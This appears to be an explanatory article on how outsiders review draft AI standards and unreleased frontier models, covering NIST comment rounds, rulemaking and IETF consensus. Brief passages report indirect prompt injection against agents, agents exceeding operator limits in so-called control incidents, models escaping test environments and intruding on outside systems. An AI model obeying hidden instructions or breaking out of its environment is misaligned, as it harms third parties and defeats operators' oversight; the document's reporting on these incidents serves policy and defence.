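# Public comment and expert review in frontier AI standards and pre-release assessments

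## What is reviewed before approval, and who reviews it

AI companies, governments and standards bodies often ask outsiders to review documents before they are final and AI systems before a company releases them. The documents are technical standards, guidelines or codes of practice on how developers should test, secure or describe their systems. The systems are usually frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time.

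In a public comment round, anyone can comment on a published draft. In expert review, the organiser picks the reviewers, often because the material is secret or few people can judge it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement and standards agency, has used both open gatherings and selected groups in its recent work on AI incidents. MeriTalk reported that more than 400 people from government, industry, universities and civil society joined an early workshop. But when NIST and two security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and testing, the feedback ExecutiveGov described came from members of one task group in a NIST consortium.

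### Documents and releases

A standards body can publish a full draft online for anyone to check, and it can correct mistakes in another draft or a later edition. An unreleased model is a trade secret, and some test results, such as those on weapons, would be dangerous to publish, so the developer usually chooses who gets access, how much and for how long. Mistakes in approving a model are also harder to undo. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that people have already downloaded.

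Each kind of reviewer produces something different. People who review a draft standard suggest changes to its wording. Outside evaluators, who don't work for the developer, test a model and report what it did. Other experts may read the developer's safety case, a structured written argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use, and judge whether the evidence supports that argument.

The US *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* works on both documents and models. According to its NIST page, its tasks include guidelines, help with voluntary industry standards, voluntary agreements with developers, and unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, such as the ability to help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons.

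CAISSI is the office's third name. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described its primary role as "more or less the same" after that change. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, the new term covers the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI, and agencies don't have to change older documents. "SI" in a federal document therefore doesn't mean that a system exceeds human ability.

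### The usual order of events

Procedures vary a good deal, but most of them run through some version of these steps:

1. The organiser makes the draft or the model available. For a model this may mean early access to the system, or to the developer's test results.
2. The organiser announces a time limit. For a draft this is the comment period.
3. Outsiders send comments or run tests.
4. The organiser answers. A careful one publishes a disposition of comments, a record of which comments it accepted, accepted in part or rejected, and why.
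5. The organiser deals with the objections that remain, by redrafting, adding safeguards, or explaining why it will go ahead anyway.
6. Whoever holds the authority approves the document or the release.
7. Anyone with a right of appeal can ask for a check on the decision.

The revision of Circular A-119, which tells US federal agencies how to use standards written outside government, illustrates steps 1 to 6 and how long they can take. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal budgets and regulation, asked for information in March 2012, held a workshop that May and received about 70 comments. In February 2014 it published a draft, which drew over 80 more. The final text took effect on 27 January 2016.

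OMB (2016) published its responses to comments alongside the final text. The draft had called on standards bodies to offer meaningful opportunities to participate "at all stages", but OMB removed that phrase after several commenters considered the requirement a burden. The draft had also promised participants "full access" to one another's views and objections. After commenters warned of micromanagement, OMB narrowed the passage and explained that it wanted an adequate record for resolving objections and appeals. Both edits reduced standards bodies' duties to participants, and readers can see and dispute that only because OMB published its reasons.

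The later steps of review are often more limited for a model. The developer may answer its evaluators in private, and the evaluators usually have nobody to appeal to.

### Comment, objection, vote, veto, appeal

These words describe different powers, and an outsider should find out early which of them a given round confers.

A comment is any remark on the draft, such as "Clause 4 needs an example", and the organiser may act on it or ignore it. An objection is a stated reason why the draft or release should not go ahead as it stands, such as "Clause 4 lets a developer skip the test, so do not publish." In some bodies, the people in charge must consider and answer an objection before they proceed, but their answer need not satisfy the objector. This is the idea behind the "rough consensus" of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a volunteer body that writes internet standards.

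*A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (Office of the Federal Register, 2013) explains that a US agency may not base its final rule on how many comments supported or opposed it. The agency has to reason from the record, which includes the comments along with the data and expert opinion it has gathered. Participants sometimes organise hundreds of identical letters, as if comments were counted like votes. This is largely wasted effort in US rulemaking, and one letter with new evidence can matter more than the whole campaign.

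A veto lets a single participant stop a decision, and outsiders hardly ever get one. US law has something close to it for routine matters. An agency may publish a "direct final rule" that takes effect on a set date unless a substantive adverse comment arrives in time. If one does, the agency must withdraw the rule, but it can then start again with an ordinary proposal, so the objector gains only a full round of comment.

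An appeal is a request to review a decision that has already been made. Many appeals concern only procedure. An appellant may be able to show that the committee gave too little notice of a meeting but still have no way to reopen the technical choice made there.

### Rules, consensus standards and company decisions

Most of the procedures for AI borrow from one of three older arrangements, two of which rest on American law and policy.

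US federal agencies make most binding rules through notice-and-comment rulemaking. Section 553 of the *Administrative Procedure Act* requires an agency to announce a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. The notice must cite the agency's legal authority and give either the text or substance of the rule or a description of the issues. The agency must then let interested people submit "written data, views, or arguments", consider what they submit, and publish a short statement of the rule's basis and purpose. Interested people can also petition an agency at any time to issue, change or repeal a rule.

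Federal agencies normally accept comments for 30 to 60 days, and for 180 days or more on some complex rules, according to the Office of the Federal Register. Agencies can extend the period or add a second one for people to reply to each other's comments, but they generally don't have to read late comments. Some seek views before they have a draft, by publishing an "advance notice" or by bringing interest groups together to negotiate the text. In the final rule, the agency responds to the major criticisms and explains why it did not choose other solutions. If it wants to make major changes, it may have to publish a new proposal first. People harmed by the rule can argue in court that the agency exceeded its powers, skipped the required procedure or acted arbitrarily, and the court can set the rule aside if it agrees.

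Much of what governments write about frontier AI falls outside this duty. Section 553 exempts policy statements, agencies' interpretations of existing law, and rules on military affairs, foreign affairs and government contracts. It also does not apply to NIST's voluntary guidance, which creates no legal requirements. NIST may still choose to invite comments, as it did until 31 March 2026 on its draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, but a commenter whose objection it ignored would probably have little basis for a lawsuit.

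NIST follows a more extensive procedure for its Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS), which apply to federal computer systems. *Procedures for Developing FIPS (Federal Information Processing Standards) Publications* lists the usual steps, which include notices in the Federal Register, comment periods of 30 to 90 days, and a public summary of the comments with links to the originals. The Secretary of Commerce approves the final standard. How much a comment matters therefore depends more on the type of document than on which agency drafted it.

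The voluntary consensus standard is the second arrangement. Here a private association or technical society writes the text, and government comes in mostly as a user. OMB defines such a body in Circular A-119 by five features of its process:

- Openness: interested parties can take part without discrimination, and the procedures are transparent.
- Balance: a broad range of parties has meaningful involvement, and no single interest dominates the decisions.
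- Due process: the body has public written procedures, gives adequate notice and enough time to review drafts, lets participants see each other's views and objections, and resolves conflicts impartially.
- Appeals: someone impartial hears complaints about procedure.
- Consensus: the participants reach general agreement, though not necessarily unanimity, after fair and open consideration of comments and objections.

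Federal agencies must use standards of this kind in their regulations and purchases instead of government-written ones, unless that would be unlawful or impractical. An agency that uses a government-written standard instead must report its reasons. The circular governs only agencies, so a private body that lacks some of the five features can still publish standards, and an agency may adopt them if no consensus standard is suitable.

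Standards bodies that lack these five features can face costly antitrust claims. A 2004 US law requires the same features of bodies that it shields from the harshest form of antitrust liability, under which a court condemns conduct without weighing its effects. Contreras (2019) describes a suit by the firm NSS against AMTSO, which sets standards for testing anti-malware products. AMTSO claimed protection under the law. The Justice Department intervened in June 2019 to argue that the court should not dismiss the claims yet, because whether AMTSO qualified was a question of fact.

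Balance will probably be the hardest of the five to achieve for frontier AI, because a few companies employ many of the people with inside knowledge of these systems. A formally open process can still be unbalanced. OMB tells agencies to look at fees and modes of participation, which can keep out small firms, public interest groups and the general public.

The third arrangement is a company's decision to release its own product, which involves little formal procedure. Unless a law grants it, the public has no right to see an unreleased model, comment on it or get an answer. The company may invite outside evaluators and may publish their findings in its system card, the report on tests and safeguards that usually appears on release day. It may also ignore the findings. The evaluators can exert influence by declining to vouch for the model or, if their contract allows it, by publishing their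 own account.

Recent US policy has added scrutiny but hasn't changed who decides whether a model is released. Executive Order 14409 set up a voluntary government review of the most capable models before release. In September 2026, the heads of six large technology companies signed an accord at the White House that commits them to internal evaluations, audits by an external firm and reviews by each company's board, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The accord is also voluntary, and none of these checks gives the public anything to comment on.

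A voluntary standard becomes binding when a law or regulation adopts it, when a government or other buyer makes it a condition of purchase, or when the parties to a contract include it. NIST's guide to secure software development, SP 800-218, became binding through purchasing in September 2022, when OMB told agencies to obtain a statement of compliance from software producers. It lost that force on 23 January 2026, when OMB withdrew the requirement. Mondaq's *OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate in Favor of a Risk-Based Approach* describes both decisions.

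The table sets out who may speak and who decides in the main bodies that deal with advanced AI.

| Body or process | What it reviews | Who may speak | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| US agency making a binding rule | Proposed rule | Anyone | The agency, subject to the courts |
| NIST, including CAISSI, writing guidance | Draft voluntary guideline | Anyone, if NIST opens a comment period; otherwise invited experts | NIST |
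| IETF | Draft internet standard | Anyone who joins the discussion | Its steering group, after judging consensus |
| ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies | Draft international standard | Experts whom national standards bodies appoint; others through those bodies | National bodies, by vote |
| CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies | Draft European standard | Mainly national delegations and their experts | National members, by weighted vote |
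| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Draft code | Developers, experts and civil society groups that joined the process | Independent chairs settle the text; the European Commission and the member states' AI Board assess it |
| AI company | Its own unreleased model or safety case | Evaluators and reviewers whom it invites | The company |
| US review under Executive Order 14409 | Model above a classified capability threshold | Government evaluators | The company, since the review is voluntary |

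## Running a public comment round on a government draft

Since 2024 NIST has consulted outsiders on a series of documents about AI and computer security, but its process has varied. It began some consultations with questions and others with a full draft. It kept comment rounds open for between about six weeks and three months, published some sets of comments but not others, and issued one important text with no visible public round. NIST can make these choices under notice-and-comment law because the documents are not binding.

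### Questions first, or a draft

In January 2026 CAISI began preparing guidance on securing AI agents, which are systems that take actions on their own, such as running code or sending messages. It started with a request for information, a published list of questions that anyone may answer, and allowed 60 days for responses. According to FedScoop's *NIST AI center looks for input on agentic AI security, best practices*, the centre hoped that developers, organisations that deploy agents and security researchers would send real examples of deployments and of how people had managed the risks.

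*Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) counts more than 80 substantive comments. The commenters included Google, Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, along with banking associations, security vendors, university researchers, California's privacy regulator and the Japanese committee that works on international AI standards. Nearly all of them wanted NIST to extend its existing security frameworks to cover agents rather than write a new one. If NIST had started by drafting a new framework, it would have learned this only after doing the work.

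Many filers also agreed that the main threat is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file and the agent obeys them when it reads it. Perplexity, CrowdStrike and others argued that training a model to refuse such instructions isn't enough, and that operators need at least one fixed control outside the model. An agency can collect this kind of practical consensus with little effort by asking for comments before it drafts.

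One theme from the filings seems to have turned up later in a NIST text. Anthropic and Microsoft both argued that the federal definition of a security incident doesn't fit an agent that causes harm on a system it has permission to be on. Seven months later, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defined a new category, the "SI control incident", in which an agent breaks the limits its operator set by taking significant actions that nobody instructed. A footnote explains that the AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas the computer system is the target of an ordinary cybersecurity incident. The March filings may have prompted the new category, but so may a workshop on AI incidents that NIST held in May, or events that summer. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* cites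 a CyberScoop report that the guidance followed a summer in which several companies said their models had escaped from test environments.

Open questions can miss important issues because people mostly answer what the agency asked. NIST's questions covered threats, security practices, ways of assessing agents, limits on where agents operate, and broader policy and research. They did not explicitly cover competition, and Wallsten and Oh Lam found only one filer, the small developers' association ACT, that raised it directly. ACT warned that guidance written with the largest cloud companies in mind could lock small developers out. Wallsten and Oh Lam see a particular risk in agent identity, meaning the credentials that show which agent is acting and what it may do. Several filers were promoting their own designs, and a firm whose design NIST adopts could gain a lasting advantage.

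A request for information comes before a draft round and can't replace it, because commenters can't object to a choice the agency hasn't made. If NIST later picks one identity design, the rival firms and their customers will need a second chance to comment, this time on the actual wording.

NIST has also sought comments at an earlier stage of drafting. Ferraro's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* describes an "initial preliminary draft" of guidelines on applying NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to organisations that adopt AI. NIST meant the draft to convey its current thinking, and took comments until 30 January 2026 to help shape later versions. This approach gives readers something definite to respond to before NIST commits to the details.

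Asking for comments before drafting can also make the process very long. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Input on Information Security Handbook Revision* (2026) reports that NIST asked for comments on its security handbook for executives in January 2024, before it had a draft of the revision, and published the draft in October 2026. A gap of nearly three years may be tolerable for a handbook last issued in 2006, but guidance on AI agents that took that long would probably be useless.

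An organiser can attach questions even to a full draft. NIST did this with AI 800-2, its draft guide to automated benchmark evaluations, in which software runs a model through a fixed set of tests and scores the answers. NIST asked which practices were missing, which were already established and which were only emerging, and when benchmarks are less useful than other kinds of test. It accepted comments in any form, including a marked-up copy of the draft or a plain list of points. The option to send a plain list matters for small organisations, which may have one useful correction and no time to write a formal letter.

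### How long to leave the round open

NIST allowed 60 days for comments on AI 800-2 and 90 days for comments on SP 2400-801, the draft it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is how much more people can do with an AI system than without it. For example, an evaluator might give one group of novices a model and another group only a search engine, then compare how well each does on a laboratory task.

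The subject may justify the longer period. A reviewer can often test advice about benchmarks within days, but testing advice about uplift studies may require recruiting people and supervising them for weeks. But the 90 days include Thanksgiving, Christmas and New Year, so the extra month adds less than a full month of working time.

Both comment periods are at or above NIST's recent norm. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) allowed 60 days for comments on a draft about the security of AI computing facilities. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) allowed about six and a half weeks for comments on a guide to technology risk. NIST allowed the same amount of time for its 2025 drafts on protecting "controlled unclassified information", which is sensitive but not secret government information.

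| NIST draft | Comment period | Days |
|---|---|---|
| AI 800-1, misuse of AI models (second draft) | 15 January to 15 March 2025 | 59 |
| Protection of controlled unclassified information | 29 September to 14 November 2025 | 46 |
| AI 800-2, benchmark evaluations | 30 January to 31 March 2026 | 60 |
| SP 800-239, security of AI data centres | 27 July to 25 September 2026 | 60 |
| SP 800-100, security handbook for executives | 12 October to 4 December 2026 | 53 |
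| SP 800-221, managing technology risk | 22 October to 7 December 2026 | 46 |
| SP 2400-801, uplift evaluations | 24 November 2026 to 22 February 2027 | 90 |

A short comment period favours organisations that employ people to watch for government notices. A university group may hear of the draft two weeks late, and a coalition of charities needs time to get every member to agree to its letter. Commenters with three months rather than three weeks may also be able to run a test and send the results, which are far more useful to the drafters than an opinion about the test method.

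During a long comment period, people go on working without the guidance. For example, if the three agencies had published the October incident practices as a draft on 16 October with a 60-day comment period, the round would have closed on 15 December, and revisions would have pushed the final text into 2027. Meanwhile, companies were training the agents that the practices cover. An agency in this position can issue the text for immediate use, invite comments at the same time, and set a date for the next version. This gives outsiders less influence over the first version but some over the second.

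Two comment rounds of moderate length are often better than one long round. With only one round, nobody outside the agency can comment on the changes the agency makes in response to comments. NIST avoided this problem by putting AI 800-1 out for comment twice.

### Who gets asked

The public doesn't appear to have seen the October incident practices before the agencies issued them. The agencies called the document Version 1.0, not a draft. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* and The Vanguard USA mention feedback from the consortium's Task Group 8 but no public comment period. Frances Green, a lawyer and contributing task force member of the consortium, doesn't mention one either in her detailed summary for the National Law Review.

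The wider community had discussed the problems five months earlier, at NIST's workshop on 14 May, but had no draft text to review. NIST published the workshop's findings on 2 November (*Workshop on SI Incident Management*, 2026), seventeen days after the practices came out, so participants could not check NIST's account of their views before it used them.

According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST said in the report that it planned to convene Task Group 8, and described the practices as a document still to come. The report was presumably written before either happened and published afterward. Its wording suggests that the task group began its work after the workshop, and so had at most five months to review the practices.

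NIST planned to fill the group with organisations that develop and evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks, and the agencies wrote the practices for almost exactly the same organisations. These organisations know how agents behave in training and which controls are practical, and they may speak more freely in a closed group about incidents they haven't made public. But the practices would constrain their work, so they have an interest in keeping the demands light. Without a public round, nobody with the opposite interest had a formal opportunity to object.

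Criticism came after publication instead, in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* In it, the co-founder of the security company Mitiga points out that about half of the incidents AI companies had disclosed since July reached an outside party. The victims included Hugging Face, an Australian government health portal and US State Department forms, and none of them was training or evaluating an agent at the time. The agencies name trainers and evaluators as their main audience, so the victims get little advice on detecting or responding to an intruding agent.

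The criticism is partly fair. The agencies tell developers to set up channels for outsiders to report incidents, and to notify anyone whose systems an agent has compromised, but these duties towards victims don't tell the victims what to do. Mitiga sells security services to the kind of organisation its co-founder wants NIST to address. That is a reason for caution about the article's ten recommended changes, but it doesn't affect the basic observation.

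The article also criticizes the practices for telling operators to monitor the model, the software around it, the host computer and the network, but not identity, the layer of accounts and access tokens through which a deployed agent acts. A public comment round might not have helped here, because NIST already had many filings about agent identity from its January request, including ones from Okta, Twilio and Cloudflare. The agencies may have had good reasons to leave the subject for other guidance, but they published no record of the feedback, so readers can't tell.

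Consultation matters just as much even though the practices are voluntary. Green expects them to become the benchmark for judging whether a company designed and deployed its AI with reasonable care. Wallsten and Oh Lam make the same argument about NIST's standards in general, and add that government buyers and insurers tend to adopt them too. A company might therefore have to explain to a court why it ignored practices it had no opportunity to comment on.

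An agency that has to use a closed group can limit the damage fairly easily by naming the members, publishing a summary of what they asked for and what changed as a result, and opening the first version to comments from everyone else.

### Following a comment into the next draft

NIST AI 800-1 is the best case for tracing how comments affect a draft. It is a set of voluntary guidelines on the misuse of "dual-use foundation models", general-purpose models that people could use for harm, such as building weapons or breaking into computers. The U.S. AI Safety Institute, later renamed CAISI, published the first public draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, in 2024. After receiving comments from more than 70 experts, the institute released a second draft in January 2025 and summarised the main changes in NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation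 Models*.

Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) made one of the more useful submissions, *Request for Comment on the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute’s Draft Document* (2024). Three of its requests show how much the outcomes of comments can vary.

The first request was for guidance aimed at other companies in the supply chain. The Stanford researchers argued that model developers can't deal with every kind of risk, and that others along the chain need advice as well. The second draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), has a new section for eight such groups, including cloud providers, platforms that host models, app stores, outside evaluators and ordinary users. For each, the institute suggests a few steps, such as terms of service that reduce misuse. Stanford had asked for guidance similar to what developers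 were getting, but the section is only about two pages long, so a disposition of comments could fairly list the request as "accepted in part".

They also wanted the institute to protect open models, whose weights anyone can download. Some of the first draft's advice, such as monitoring how customers use a model, is hard to follow once people run copies on their own machines. Stanford asked the institute to state explicitly that such advice should not discourage open release without evidence of "marginal risk", the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do without it.

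The institute moved some way towards this. It states in the second draft that the guidelines apply to marginal risk, and says in its summary of changes that it adapted them for developers of open models. But the section on scope doesn't include the assurance that Stanford wanted, so a developer still has to work out whether its model adds any risk. Under Stanford's wording, the lack of evidence would have counted in favour of release.

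The third request, about repeatable tests, is much harder to trace. In the first draft, the institute told developers to describe each evaluation "in enough detail to reproduce it". Stanford's researchers thought this was too vague and said developers should report the prompts, the model's settings, any other model used for scoring, and how they collected and processed the data. They cited a 2024 index in which only three of 14 major developers had run tests for intentional harm that outsiders could repeat. They also cited research in which changing only the format of a prompt moved a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

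The institute added an appendix on measuring misuse risk, which is related to the request, but did not mention repeatability in its summary of changes. An outsider can't easily tell whether the institute agreed with Stanford, rejected the request or thought the appendix had dealt with it. A two-line entry in a public disposition record would have explained the decision.

The Stanford letter is nonetheless a good model for anyone writing a comment. It cites the practice and line number at issue, quotes the words, explains how a developer might misread them, offers a replacement and gives evidence that the problem exists. This detail lets a drafter act on the comment in a few minutes, which isn't possible with general praise or alarm.

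Other submitters have claimed some credit for the second draft. The AI Alliance says that NIST adopted many of its recommendations. Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) makes a more cautious claim, welcoming several changes "aligned with our earlier feedback", including more detail on timing over a model's life. The trade association SIIA had asked the institute to label practices "aspirational" where no technical guidance yet existed. The second draft does not use that label, but a footnote acknowledges that some objectives may be hard to achieve fully given the current state of the science.

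None of this proves that a particular comment caused a particular change. Several groups may have asked for the same thing, and the institute's own staff may have wanted it already. In October 2024, between the two drafts, the president directed the institute in a national security memorandum to write guidance on testing these models and managing their risks. The new appendices on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons may have resulted more from that instruction than from any comment. The institute lists the appendices separately from the changes based on public comment in its official notice of the second draft, which FR Tracker reproduces, but groups them together in its press summary.

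AI 800-1 seems to have stopped at this stage. President Trump revoked the executive order behind it on 20 January 2025, five days after the second draft came out, though the comment period continued to its scheduled end. Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* recorded the consultation as closed, with no final version listed by December 2025. In June 2026 Wallsten and Oh Lam still linked to a draft. Yet in its January request on agents, NIST had included AI 800-1 among the existing foundations that respondents should consider. An unfinished draft can therefore shape later work, and the comments on it may matter even if the final text never appears.

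NIST announced a closing date for comments on AI 800-2 but no date for a final version. It should have given one, because people who spend days on a submission deserve to know when to look for the result. If NIST missed that date, they would at least know that something had changed.

NIST also said that it didn't plan to publish the comments on AI 800-2, though it warned that the emails might be subject to public disclosure. But for the 2025 drafts on controlled unclassified information, it promised to post every comment with contact details removed. The comments on agent security are in a public online docket, which let Wallsten and Oh Lam analyse them. Some people may be more candid if they expect privacy, particularly about weaknesses in their own tests. That is a reason to let them mark passages as confidential, but it doesn't justify withholding everyone's comments.

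### Reading thousands of points

Good records take staff time, which organisers often forget to plan for. Suppose an agency receives 400 submissions that each make 8 separate points, for a total of 3,200. If four members of staff each process 40 points a day, they will finish in 20 working days.

At that rate, each point gets 12 minutes of an eight-hour day, which is enough to sort a comment, match it to a clause and write a short answer, but not to settle a dispute about statistics. If one point in ten needed half a day of expert attention, those 320 points would take 160 person-days, or another 40 working days for the same four people. The whole job, excluding redrafting, would then take 12 weeks, which is longer than a 60-day comment period.

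Software can help sort the comments. In an early attempt, the AI company Imbue used a language model to analyse the roughly 1,200 submissions from individuals to a 2023 request for comment on AI accountability. The request came from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy. Imbue's *The need for trust* describes the results.

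Imbue's staff first considered asking the model what concerns each comment raised. They got more reliable answers when they broke the task into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a commenter described a personal harm. To check the model's answers, they had colleagues answer the same questions for a sample of comments, then had a larger group of paid or volunteer readers do so for a bigger set. They rewrote confusing questions. For example, a question that combined loss of privacy with misuse of data worked badly until they asked about privacy alone. The model also had trouble with comments that relied on graphics or were not in English.

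Most commenters were pessimistic. About three quarters wanted regulation, and two thirds described a harm AI had done to some group, although only 9% described a harm to themselves. Their main worries were copyright and their own incomes. Bias and discrimination ranked low, though many experts would have put them near the top.

These figures describe the people who wrote in, and it would be wrong to treat them as a poll. As Imbue acknowledges, 21% of the commenters said they were artists, compared with 1.6% of the US workforce. The results are also rather old, and a current model would probably make fewer mistakes. The method is less dated, because an agency using a new model on new comments still needs people to check a sample before it trusts the count.

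A count of concerns is only a small part of what an agency needs. If one engineer in 1,200 notices that a recommended safeguard can't work, that comment may be the most valuable in the round, but it will barely show up in a table of percentages. Staff should use a model to group similar points and find duplicates, then read for themselves anything that contains new evidence or a specific objection.

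Mass campaigns make duplicates a serious problem. The worst known case in the United States is the Federal Communications Commission's 2017 round on net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. The New York Attorney General's office (2021), in *Fake Comments*, found that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies produced about 8.5 million of them, many in the names of real people without their consent. One college student generated another 7.7 million with simple software.

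Language models remove the easiest way to spot such a campaign, which is to look for repeated wording. Max Weiss, then a Harvard student, showed this in 2019 with a model that is now primitive. *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished from Human Submissions* describes how he generated 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's public health insurance and submitted them to a federal website, where they made up more than half of all the comments in the round. People he asked to tell them from real comments did no better than chance.

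The harm this does depends on what the agency wants from the round. The agency can still use a correct technical point from a comment written with AI. A false personal story is worse, because a personal story is useful as evidence only if it happened. So staff don't need to verify every name, but they should verify any experience they intend to rely on.

The workload is harder to avoid. Staff can treat a million identical letters as one point, but if a campaign sends 40,000 differently worded letters with 8 points each, the four people in the illustration would need 2,000 working days to clear them at their old rate. They would have to let software do most of the grouping, and it might miss some points.

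### Whether comments change the text

AI 800-1 is a single case, and the people best placed to judge it have reasons to exaggerate their influence. Larger studies of American rulemaking compare many drafts with the final rules. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee examined about 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. Readers coded whether commenters wanted more or less regulation and whether the final rule had moved in that direction. Yackee and Yackee found that agencies shifted towards what business commenters wanted, with no comparable influence for anyone else. The effect was stronger when businesses submitted a larger share of the comments.

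The study is old, and it covers binding rules. NIST may be freer to ignore companies when it writes voluntary guidance, though it also depends on them to adopt it. A statistical link between comments and changes also can't rule out other influences, since the businesses that comment may be lobbying in private too. Still, the finding is a warning for AI rounds, where companies and their trade associations often supply a large share of the comments. An organiser who wants other views will probably have to seek them out.

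China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, released draft rules on generative AI services for public comment on 11 April 2023. It took comments until 10 May, about half the time that NIST gave for AI 800-2. People could respond through a government website, by email or by post. The regulator did not promise in its notice to publish or answer the comments.

The regulator and six other government bodies softened several provisions in the final rules, which they issued that July. For example, the draft would have required providers to guarantee that their training data was true and accurate, but the final rules only require effective measures to improve its truth and accuracy. Companies and legal scholars had criticised the draft requirement as impossible to meet, and they may well have persuaded the regulator. Without a public record of comments and answers, people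 comparing the two texts can see the change but not who asked for it or why the regulator agreed.

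## Settling objections in open volunteer standards bodies

Anyone can look up who objected to an internet standard and how its drafters answered, but nobody can do this for the Chinese rules. The IETF works mostly on public mailing lists and keeps the archives. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes standards for web pages and browsers, publishes its rulings on formal objections with its reasons. Both bodies must address objections before they approve a text, and neither decides by simply counting supporters.

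### How a draft moves through the IETF

The IETF's basic rules date from 1996, when Scott Bradner wrote RFC 2026. (RFC stands for Request for Comments, the IETF's name for the documents it publishes.) According to the IETF's *Process Document Consolidation (procon)*, more than 20 later RFCs have updated those rules or RFC 2418, the companion rules for working groups. *The Internet Standards Process* (Salz and Bradner, 2026) would replace RFC 2026 and several of its updates with a single document that keeps the same time limits. It was still in a working-group last call in July 2026, so RFC 2026 remained in force.

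An objector has several chances to speak as a draft moves through these steps:

1. The authors post an Internet-Draft, a public working text, and anyone can criticise it on the working group's mailing list. The draft has to be public for at least two weeks before the group can recommend it.
2. The chairs hold a working-group last call. They set a closing date, ask whether the draft is ready, and then judge whether the group has reached rough consensus.
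3. The group recommends the draft to its area director, the volunteer who oversees a field such as security.
4. The Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), which is made up mainly of the area directors, announces an IETF-wide last call. This lasts at least two weeks, or at least four if the draft did not come from a working group. The IESG accepts comments from anyone.
5. The members of the IESG review the draft and publish their positions on it. Any of them can hold it back with a "Discuss".
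6. The IESG approves the draft or sends it back.
7. People who disagree with a decision can appeal within two months of its becoming public.

The longer last call in step 4 makes sense because no working group has tested the draft, and many readers will see it for the first time. The IESG can extend either period. It doesn't have to follow the working group's recommendation, and after a controversial last call it can return the draft to the group or hold it until a new working group forms.

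An area director who finds a problem serious enough to stop publication enters a Discuss position and states the reasons in the IETF's public online tracker. The IESG normally can't approve the draft until the director withdraws the position. Usually the authors change the text or explain why the problem isn't real. A Discuss is therefore the nearest thing to a veto in the IETF, but under IESG guidance, directors shouldn't use one merely because they dislike a choice that the working group made knowingly. If one director won't give way, the IESG can hold a fallback vote.

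An ordinary participant can't enter a Discuss but can write to a director who can. This is one reason to send a serious objection during the IETF-wide last call even if the working group has already rejected it. Review at this stage is also tougher than the written rules suggest. IETF's *Process Document Anachronisms* (2026) describes in-depth reviews, during both the last call and the IESG's discussions, that go beyond what RFC 2026 requires.

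Anyone who disputes a working group's recommendation can appeal, even if they took no part in the group. They start with the chairs, then go to the area director, the whole IESG and finally the Internet Architecture Board (IAB), a separate committee. They must argue either that the group didn't adequately consider their views or that it made a technical mistake that seriously endangers the quality of its work.

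The IAB can annul an IESG decision, but it can't approve a draft in the IESG's place. The IAB's decision can be appealed only to the trustees of the Internet Society, the IETF's parent organisation, and only on the claim that the rules themselves are unfair. IAB (2026) requires an appellant to identify the decision, the grounds and the remedy sought.

### Rough consensus, and the hundred against five

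The IETF has no list of members, so it can't hold a meaningful vote. Instead, chairs sometimes ask the people in a room to hum for or against a proposal, which gives a sense of how strongly people feel without producing a number.

*On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014, RFC 7282) gives the fullest account of the reasoning. Resnick's test is whether the group has addressed every issue, even if it has not accommodated all of them. To address an issue, the group has to consider it properly and have a reason for going ahead.

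Resnick concludes that, unlike in a vote, a hundred people for a draft and five against may not amount to rough consensus. Suppose the five point out that a protocol will flood the network with traffic and has no way to slow down. If nobody answers that objection, the group does not have rough consensus, even if another hundred people write in support.

In the second case, five people support a draft and a hundred oppose it. The chair may still find rough consensus if the five are the active members of a small group and the hundred arrive at the last call to repeat one objection that the group has already considered and answered. Under this rule, the millions of fake comments on net neutrality would have gained their organisers very little.

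The argument works best when a group can test the objection. Engineers can simulate the congested network and find out whether the five are right. The argument is much weaker when people want different things. If a publisher objects that a standard would reduce its readership, the group can understand and answer the objection without removing the reason for it. The chair then has to decide whose interest should give way, and RFC 7282 gives little guidance on that. A standard that set an acceptable level of risk from an AI model would raise the same difficulty.

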